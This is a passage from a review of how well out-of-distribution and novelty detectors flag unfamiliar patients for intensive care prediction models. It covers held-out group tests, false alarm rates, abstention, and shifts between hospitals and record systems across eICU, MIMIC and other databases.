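| | Density and local fit | Forest's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not flagged | 1,424 | 2,139 |
| Wrong predictions among them | 0 | 129 |
| Patients flagged | 1,732 | 1,027 |
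| Wrong predictions among them | 467 (27%) | 348 (34%) |
| Women flagged | 56% | 34% |
| Men flagged | 53% | 30% |

Zero errors among 1,424 intensive care patients is surprisingly good, and the published counts omit ten of the deaths that the forest missed, so someone should repeat the test. The forest predicted death for only 61 patients, although 478 died, so nearly all its correct predictions were of survival. Predicting survival for everyone is right 95% of the time where 5% of similar patients die, but only 60% of the time where 40% die. Local fit, like entropy, therefore partly measures how ill a patient is. This could explain why both methods flagged men almost as often as women.

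Local fit has a more basic limitation with new diseases, because the similar patients with known outcomes all had familiar ones. If a new disease makes an ordinary oxygen reading more dangerous, a patient with that disease can still pass the check because the model was accurate for earlier patients with the same reading.

Nobody can reliably estimate a model's errors in advance for a truly new patient group. This favors a warning by default, which the hospital can drop once outcomes show that the model predicts well for the group. Testing the model on held-out groups can provide some of this evidence early, but only for kinds of patients that some hospital has already treated.

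### Calibrating a detector on held-out groups

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed using held-out groups to set the level at which a record counts as unfamiliar. One of their examples is an online marketplace that sorts listings into product categories. The software should reject a listing only if its category is missing from the table of examples, not because the seller is new. They call the seller an entity and the category a class. They note that some earlier tests on tabular data did the opposite, treating a new patient group as the thing to detect.

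A random split puts rows from the same entities, such as sellers, in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't measure how often detectors wrongly flag new entities. On six tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the test rows from these familiar entities with rows from new entities in known classes. The AUROC for detecting unknown classes fell by 5.2 to 15.8 points out of 100 for all eight detectors, and their ranking changed.

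Their method, context-calibrated detection (CCD), works with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. CCD splits the entities in the table into at most five sets, removes one set at a time, and scores its rows against the rows that remain. The results show how rows from new entities normally score. CCD then measures a new row against this reference instead of against familiar rows. It does so for three distances and for the model's confidence, and combines them:

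s = (v + a × u) / (1 + a)

Here *v* combines the three distances, giving less weight to those that shift most for new entities, and *u* is the model's calibrated lack of confidence. The weight *a* is the share of rows where the model's confidence stays above 90% when the row's entity is missing from the table. If *a* is 0.25, *u* gets a fifth of the total weight.

CCD averaged an AUROC of 0.818 across 14 tables, compared with 0.744 for a nearest-neighbor score tuned to react as little as possible to new entities. But with the threshold set to catch 95% of rows from unknown classes, CCD still flagged half of the rows it should have accepted.

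In most held-out group tests, the ordinary test patients come from the same wards and years as the training patients, and a few are the same people. After a hospital starts using a model, its ordinary patients will come from later years and may score as more unfamiliar. The false positive rates in published tests are therefore probably too low. Researchers could check this in eICU by taking the ordinary test patients from hospitals left out of training.

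The calibration could carry over too. A patient's novelty score might be higher than 95% of ordinary patients' scores but higher than only 70% of scores from wards left out of training. That score would trigger a warning on the first comparison but not on the second. A hospital could compare new patients only with held-out groups for which the model predicted well. A warning would then mean that the patient is less familiar to the model than nearly everyone in those groups.

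The rule about what to accept suits a model that chooses between diagnoses, where a new disease is an unknown class, but it does not carry over to models that predict death. No patient belongs to an unknown class in those models, so the rule would accept newborns even if the model was trained on adults. CCD's calibration also assumes that future entities resemble random draws from the same pool as past ones. That may be roughly true of the next hospital to join a large network, but it was not true of COVID-19.

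### How many alarms would be right?

Most patients on an ordinary day are familiar, so even a modest false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar and the threshold catches 95% of them, which is 19. If *f* is the false positive rate among the other 980, then

share of alarms that are right = 19 / (19 + 980 × f)

At a false positive rate of 80%, there are 784 false alarms, and about 2% of all alarms are right. At 5%, there are 49 false alarms, and 28% of all alarms are right.

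Azizmalayeri and colleagues published false positive rates at 95% detection for real groups. The table puts some of the better ones into the formula.

| Unfamiliar patients | Signal | False positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (eICU) | Maximum probability, transformer | 93.8% | 919 | 2.0% |
| Aged 70 or under (MIMIC-IV) | Autoencoder | 90.7% | 889 | 2.1% |
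| Not white (eICU) | Nearest neighbors, ResNet | 88.3% | 865 | 2.1% |
| Other care units (MIMIC-IV) | Nearest neighbors, transformer | 70.7% | 693 | 2.7% |
| MIMIC-IV patients, after training on eICU | Autoencoder | 17.5% | 172 | 10% |
| eICU patients, after training on MIMIC-IV | Autoencoder | 0.2% | 2 | 90% |

Picking patients at random would be right 2% of the time, so staff learn almost nothing from the alarms for the first four groups. HI-VAE had a false positive rate of only 44.5% for the other care units, but that rate varied by about 22 points between runs, and even at 44.5% only 4% of alarms would be right. Alarms are reasonably informative only for patients from a different database, and how informative they are depends on the signal. The autoencoder did much better after training on MIMIC-IV, whereas the normalizing flow did better after training on eICU, with a false positive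 rate of 0.0% compared with 35.9% after training on MIMIC-IV.

A hospital could accept missing more of the unfamiliar patients. Vasiliuk and colleagues fix the share of ordinary scans that pass, rather than the share of unfamiliar ones caught, because they expect unfamiliar scans to be rare. A detection AUROC of 0.79 is about the best any signal reaches for the other care units. If that signal's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary patients would catch roughly 6 of the 20 unfamiliar ones in every 1,000 patients. Staff could manage the resulting 55 alarms, 11% of them correct, but they would get no warning about the other 14 unfamiliar patients.

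Alarms are right more often after a sudden change, but they may be no more useful. If a new referral rule made 200 of the 1,000 patients unfamiliar, 25% of alarms from the nearest-neighbor signal for care units would be right, compared with 20% of random picks.

In these figures, an alarm also counts as correct whenever the patient is unfamiliar. If the model predicts well for half of the unfamiliar patients, only half of the correct alarms prevent a mistake. For groups within one hospital, it makes more sense to check patients' records directly for traits absent from training, such as an age or diagnosis code, and to keep novelty alarms for large differences, such as a faulty sensor or another hospital's data format.

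### Withholding the prediction

Software can respond to an unfamiliar patient by withholding the prediction, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical models should be able to return "I don't know". They describe a way to decide when, which assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong one, and α to abstaining. Abstaining whenever the chance of error is greater than α gives the lowest expected penalty. For a patient with a 13% risk of death, the better yes-or-no answer is survival, which has a 13% chance of being wrong. The model should abstain if α is 0.10 and answer if α is 0.20.

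This policy works only if the predicted risk is about right. One model in *BEDS-Bench*, trained on newborns, appeared to give nearly every adult a risk close to zero. Under this policy, such a model would almost never abstain on adults. Kompa and colleagues also describe a more general policy, in which a separate function determines whether the model makes a prediction. A novelty score could serve as that function, but the model would then abstain on any patient the score wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

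Kompa and colleagues suggest that software could abstain by telling a doctor to take a second look, while still displaying the prediction. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of clinical language models, distinguishes between asking for more information about the patient and handing the case to a clinician. This distinction matters for unfamiliar patients because an extra creatinine test may help if the model can use the result, but no test on the patient can make up for a disease missing from the training data.

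*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed simulated cases of acute respiratory failure with an AI system that gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. In one version, the system withheld predictions that were likely to do harm and told the clinicians that it had done so. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, but it also made clinicians more likely to leave out a treatment that the patient needed. The experiment assumed that the system could already identify harmful predictions. A detector with a false positive rate of 70% or more would also withhold most of the good ones.

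Some groups may lose more predictions to warnings than others. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, give the example of a skin lesion model trained only on people with pale skin. A user with darker skin may trigger the detector even with a good photograph. Something similar could happen with hospital records if ethnicity is one of the inputs, because many novelty scores give a high value to any rare category, even one that doesn't affect the prediction.

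Removing the flag would hide a problem if the model predicts badly for these patients, but keeping it would needlessly deprive them of a useful tool if the model predicts well. If clinicians undertreat patients when the software withholds a prediction, a group that is flagged more often could also get less treatment, so hospitals should test for this before withholding predictions. At the very least, a hospital should count flags by group and compare the model's accuracy for flagged and unflagged patients within each group. Park and colleagues recommend that developers treat a rejected but properly recorded input as evidence of a gap in the training data, which makes the developer responsible for fixing it.

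### What people do with a flag

A warning is more useful if staff can see what caused it. A heart rate of 800 is probably a typing error, and correcting it may be enough to fix the prediction. An unusual combination of genuine readings is a reason to doubt the prediction. The density check used by Nicora and colleagues is easy to explain because software can list the features that fall outside the borders of the training data. But it examines one feature at a time, so it would miss a patient with two blood test results that are each ordinary but unusual together. Methods that consider combinations can detect such a patient, but their explanations are harder to understand.

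Park and colleagues tested how people respond to a confidence score based on how novel an input is. They recruited 192 people online, not selected for medical expertise, and showed them simulated results from models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. The score ran from 0 to 100, and about 95% of familiar inputs would get 90 or more. Each participant saw 24 cases, half with the score and half without, and rated how much they trusted the result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

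People trusted results with high scores more and results with low scores less. Park and colleagues call the effect size large for high scores (0.475) and medium for low scores (0.317). The scores had a smaller effect on decisions, at 0.178 overall. That effect was 0.258 when the model reported a disease and 0.100 when it did not. The weaker effect when the model reported no disease is a concern for hospitals, where false reassurance can be the more dangerous mistake.

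The decisions in this study were hypothetical, and doctors may respond differently. Participants could also see or hear the inputs, so some may have distrusted a result because the input was plainly wrong rather than because of its score. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random to separate the two effects.

Undetected groups are more worrying because high scores have the larger effect. In the same study, a skin lesion model was 92% accurate on familiar images and 74% accurate on images from another skin lesion collection. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar images through, Mahalanobis distance detected every photograph of a face but only 10% of the images from the other collection. The other 90% would have received confidence scores of 90 or more. Scores that high made people in the experiment trust a result more than they did with no score. Until detectors get better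 at such cases, it is safer for a hospital to display a warning when a score is low and nothing when it is high.

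## How closely do held-out groups resemble real change in hospitals?

Held-out patients are real, so their records contain genuine combinations of readings that the model never trained on. But the same staff treated and measured all the patients in the database, using the same equipment and software. When a hospital really changes, its staff, equipment or software often change too.

| What can change in a hospital | What happens in a held-out group test |
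|---|---|
| Combinations of features | New combinations appear |
| Treatment | Doctors treat by the same habits as in training |
| Codes, software and equipment | All stay the same |
| How often staff measure things | Habits stay the same |
| Pace of change | All the unfamiliar patients arrive at once |
| Link between record and outcome | It may differ for the held-out group, but stays the same for everyone else |

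If patients with kidney failure die more often than others with the same readings, holding them out tests a model on a different relationship between patients' records and their outcomes. But it can't imitate a change in that relationship for the kinds of patients the model was trained on, as when a vaccine makes a familiar disease less deadly.

The treatment experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these omissions matter a lot. One of their models, PatchTST, forecasts a patient's next vital signs with a typical error of 8.93 (averaged over nine signs, each in its own units) when it trains and tests on the full mix of patients. The error is 8.92 when the model trains on some years and tests on others, 9.18 when the patients are split by type of disease, and 9.68 when they are split by age band. It rises to 12.15 when one set of patients received low doses of drugs that raise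 blood pressure and the other received high doses. Assuming that every vital sign stays the same would give a lower error, 10.83.

The age and disease splits are the ones that resemble held-out group tests, and they reduced model performance much less than the dose split did. The comparison isn't perfect, because patients on high doses are also sicker, so the dose split reflects differences in illness as well as in doctors' habits.

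### A hospital that changed its software

Researchers who use the public version of MIMIC-III can't easily test a model on later years, because its curators protected privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to use the true years. They predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. For each year from 2003 onward, they trained on all earlier years and tested on that year.

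In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The code for heart rate went from 211 to 220045, and every other measurement got a new code too. A model that used the old codes was then missing all the measurements it had been trained on, although the patients were presumably much the same as the year before. Nestor and colleagues tried the original 181 codes and a version in which clinical experts had grouped the codes into 68 quantities, so that both heart rate codes fed a single column. The table shows how far AUROC fell from the first test year to the worst later year. The last two models are neural networks that process the measurements hour by hour.

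| Model | Original codes | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

No held-out group test could have produced these losses, because every patient in such a test has records in the same format. Software could catch this failure by checking for missing codes, but smaller changes are harder to notice. In 2004, for example, staff began recording one kind of blood pressure reading much more often. If a model uses the number of measurements as a feature, its predictions could change even if nobody's blood pressure had.

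The experiment also shows that new data can take effect slowly. Although the models were retrained each year on all available records, including any from the new system, most did not recover quickly, possibly because old records still far outnumbered new ones. GRU-D began to recover after about two years. A held-out group test has no period in which models train on a mix of old and new records.

Predictions of death seem to worsen little over time once the records are consistent. With grouped codes, Nestor and colleagues' random forest had an AUROC of 0.86 when they split patients at random, and averaged 0.85 on future years. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a similar result over a longer gap. A model trained on MIMIC-III had an AUROC of 0.861 on patients from that database and 0.864 on patients the same hospital treated between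 2014 and 2019. The researchers had first matched 132 of the model's 135 variables and put the values on the same scale.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, though. Nestor and colleagues cite a study of kidney injury models over nine years in which the models ranked patients nearly as well throughout, but their calibration got worse.

### Telling two databases apart

Testing on a different database captures most of the changes that testing on a held-out group misses. Ulmer and colleagues treated all eICU patients as unfamiliar to models trained on MIMIC-III, and then did the reverse. When they plotted the two sets of patients in two dimensions, they hardly overlapped. The two novelty scores, from an autoencoder and PPCA, separated the databases better than any uncertainty signal did. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test with MIMIC-IV and more signals, and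 the best signals detected unfamiliar patients with an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00. They concluded that detecting far-OOD patients appears to be an almost solved problem.

But the death predictions did not get worse. In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, most of the networks had a prediction AUROC of 0.87 on the other database, in both directions, compared with about 0.85 on their own. The extra 0.02 is unexpected and deserves some caution. A hospital that installed such a model with a good novelty score would get an alarm for nearly every patient, even though the model still ranked them by risk of death as well as before.

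The most likely explanation is that the novelty scores partly reflect how a hospital records its patients. Of the 588 features that Ulmer and colleagues used, 98 count how many times staff took a measurement. Suppose one system stores a heart rate every five minutes and another every hour. Over 48 hours, the first would hold 576 readings for each patient and the second 48, so this one feature could separate the two databases perfectly, even if the patients had the same heart rates.

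The same column can also hold different measurements in different databases. eICU's blood pressure variable is "Invasive BP", a reading from a catheter in an artery, while MIMIC-III's is just called blood pressure. Many patients never need such a catheter, and once averages replace the missing readings, eICU patients without one could share the same artificial values in dozens of columns.

A detector that reacts to such things can still be useful, because it would have caught the change of software in Boston. But a score of 0.99 on another database is poor evidence that it would detect a new kind of patient in a familiar ward. To measure the effect of the recording system, researchers could train a novelty score on the last CareVue patients in Boston and test it on the first MetaVision patients there, after matching the codes. A result well above 0.5 would have to come mostly from the recording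 system, since the hospital and its patients had barely changed.

### Holding out hospitals and regions

Within eICU, researchers can hold out hospitals while keeping a common data format. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict death using patients from the US Midwest, West and Northeast. They tested it in the South, which they chose because its patients seemed the most distinct. The network had an AUROC of 0.879 there, compared with 0.852 for a network trained on patients from the South, so training in other regions did not reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not out-of-distribution.

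*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) offers the explanation that the eICU database covers so many hospitals that almost any one held out for testing resembles one in the training data. This may also be one reason why predictions worsen so little on held-out groups in eICU.

Regional tests don't all agree. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained a model on eICU hospitals in the Northeast and South and tested it on those in the West and Midwest. It found a substantial performance gap between this model and one trained on the target regions. It also found a gap in records from OCHIN, another US database, when it trained on patients from 2012 to 2021 and tested on later ones. Zhang and colleagues used different models and regions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.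 *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) chooses individual eICU hospitals by their patient populations. One has younger patients and more African Americans than usual, and another has older patients. This is close to holding out a demographic group, except that the staff and equipment change along with the patients.

Performance drops more when models move between countries. Rockenschaub and colleagues harmonized 334,812 intensive care stays from eICU, MIMIC-IV, Amsterdam and a Swiss hospital, and trained models to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. AUROC fell at new sites, and the largest drop, 0.21, came when they applied a kidney injury model trained on Amsterdam data to eICU. In Amsterdam, 72% of admissions were surgical, compared with 19% in eICU, and the median stay in intensive care was 24 hours instead of 42. Local habits could matter as well as these differences between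 patients. If one hospital orders a fixed set of tests whenever doctors suspect sepsis, a model can learn to detect the tests instead of the disease.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also warn that good results at a new hospital can be misleading. Their sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV patients. A model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 on MIMIC-IV patients, so the eICU model was well below what was possible there, even though it scored higher there than on eICU. They recommend training a second model on the new hospital's own data and reporting both results. The cross-database result of Ulmer and colleagues holds up under this comparison, because models trained on the test database did no better than models trained elsewhere.

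### Measuring unfamiliarity in patients

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) studied about 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. They focused on a training method that makes models less dependent on relationships that vary between databases, but they also found a useful way to measure how unfamiliar a hospital is. They trained a model on outside data and tested it on the new hospital's patients. Then they trained other models only on that hospital's patients, starting with 25 and adding more until the local model did equally well. If this takes 5,000 patients, the outside data are as useful as data from 5,000 local patients. A hospital where 50 are enough is very unfamiliar, because the outside data are almost no use there.

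The best strategy depends on how many local patients a hospital has:

- With very few, it should use the outside model as it is.
- With more, it should keep the outside model but adjust it to local patients.
- With many, it should ignore the outside data and train its own model.

For five of the databases, including eICU, MIMIC-IV and Amsterdam, the outside data helped as much as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped being useful once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For predicting creatinine or lactate at a children's hospital in China, the outside data helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients. This makes sense, because typical creatinine levels there were only about half to two-thirds of those in the other databases.

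This measure has an advantage over detection AUROC because it counts only the differences that affect prediction. A change in how often a system stores heart rates would barely affect it unless the model relied on the number of readings stored. Researchers could also apply it to held-out groups by finding how many epilepsy patients a model would need in its training data to match one trained without any.

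The outcome that a model predicts may also mean something slightly different at a new hospital, and no held-out group from a single database can reproduce that kind of change. Among the nine databases, two of the Chinese ones have so few blood pressure readings that Londschien and colleagues had to alter their definition of a patient without circulatory failure.

### Changing the link on purpose

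Since eICU's regions were so alike, Zhang and colleagues removed patients to make them differ. Among the patients who remained in the training regions, 60% to 80% of the men and 5% to 15% of the women died. In the South, the death rates were 10% for men and 50% for women. A network that had sex as an input learned to associate being male with dying, and its AUROC in the South was 0.65. Removing sex from the inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.77, probably because other features, such as body size, partly reveal a patient's sex.

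These death rates are unrealistic, but the experiment isolates a problem that testing on held-out groups misses. Both sets of data included many men and women, so a search for traits absent from training would not have revealed it. The relationship between sex and the outcome had changed, and a hospital can discover that only by following its patients until their outcomes are known.

### Does uncertainty rise when the change is real?

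Most of the studies in the last few sections measured only accuracy, and the few that measured uncertainty had conflicting results. When Ulmer and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on eICU, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop detected patients from the new database better than other prediction models did, and the bootstrapped ensemble and dropout improved slightly. When they swapped the databases, the improvement disappeared. They attributed the better scores to peculiarities of the training data and the learned weights.

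*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) has a more encouraging result. Its model trained on volunteers in one Alzheimer's study, ADNI, and forecast the memory scores and brain measurements of 300 people in another, OASIS-3. As expected from theory, epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high in the second study, while aleatoric uncertainty was almost the same in both (ratios of 0.98 to 1.09).

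However, these ratios compare averages, and an average can rise by a third while most individual scores still overlap, so they don't show that a warning would pick out the right people. The researchers also filled in some test scores missing from OASIS-3 with averages, which they argue hid part of the difference between the studies. It could also have exaggerated the difference, because exactly average values on several related tests are an unusual combination. Either way, a missing column again makes it harder to measure how unfamiliar the people are.

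Results were much worse when scanner settings changed. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested models that predict survival from medical scans, using scans made with different settings, such as slice thickness or exposure time. Predictions generally got worse on the unfamiliar settings. Four existing methods for detecting unfamiliar scans, including dropout, had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A hospital that changed its scanner settings could therefore have got worse predictions without a reliable warning from any of these methods.

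### Can held-out groups help a hospital choose a signal?

Even an unrealistic test could be useful if the signals that do best on held-out groups also do best when a hospital really changes. None of the four main hospital studies tested this directly, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues scored the same signals on held-out groups and on a second database, so their published results allow a rough check. The table shows some of the detection AUROCs. In each pair of columns, the signals were trained on the same database.

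| Signal | eICU: other ethnic groups | eICU: MIMIC-IV patients | MIMIC-IV: other care units | MIMIC-IV: eICU patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PPCA | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| HI-VAE | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| DUE | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Maximum probability, plain network | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

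In eICU, the methods rank in nearly the same order in both tests, even though the scores for ethnicity are all close to chance. In MIMIC-IV, the order differs between the tests. HI-VAE is almost the best at detecting patients from other care units but one of the worst at detecting patients from another database, and DUE shows the opposite pattern.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the signals. It is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 58 combinations of signal and network, it is about 0.7 between the two eICU tests and about 0.3 between the two MIMIC-IV tests. Both figures are rough because many of the 58 combinations are closely related and rise and fall together.

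The rankings of the signals on held-out groups and on patients from the other database agreed more closely at the top than in the middle. In both eICU and MIMIC-IV, the signal that scored best on the held-out group also scored best, or tied for best, on patients from the other database. That signal was the flow in eICU but the variational autoencoder in MIMIC-IV, so a hospital would have to run the test on its own data. Patients from another database are also a questionable stand-in for change within one hospital, because a signal that detects them may be detecting a different recording system.

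Amsterdam's COVID-19 patients come closest to a test on a real change in one unit. The flow was the best score for them and for most of the held-out treatment groups. This agreement is weak evidence that held-out groups resemble real change, because the flow may have detected the COVID-19 patients' ventilators rather than their disease.

### A narrow base

Nearly everything known about these signals on patient records comes from intensive care in Boston, Amsterdam and the eICU hospitals. The four main studies share an author, and three of them test only models that predict death in hospital. Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to other kinds of health record, because intensive care data are so detailed. Intensive care patients have readings taken around the clock, while someone who sees a family doctor may have two blood tests in a year. That would leave much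 less data for a signal that depends on unusual combinations of readings.

The choice of outcome may matter just as much. Nestor and colleagues found that predictions of death hardly improved as the training data grew tenfold, and they suggest that researchers move on to harder tasks. If a year of data is enough, the main signs of approaching death are probably simple and similar in most patients, which would help explain why models predict so well for groups left out of training.

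Performance at a new hospital seems to drop more for outcomes other than death. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on three of their databases and tested them on the Swiss hospital. For death, the AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on Swiss patients. For kidney injury, it was 0.68 compared with 0.83, a loss almost three times as large. A held-out group might well need a warning when the model predicts kidney injury, even if it needs none when the model predicts death.

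When Rockenschaub and colleagues wrote their paper, only four large intensive care databases were openly available, all from the US and Europe. Londschien and colleagues have since harmonized nine, including two from China, and defined kidney and circulatory failure for all of them. They used these data to measure accuracy, but researchers could also use them to test uncertainty on harder outcomes and in more varied hospitals.
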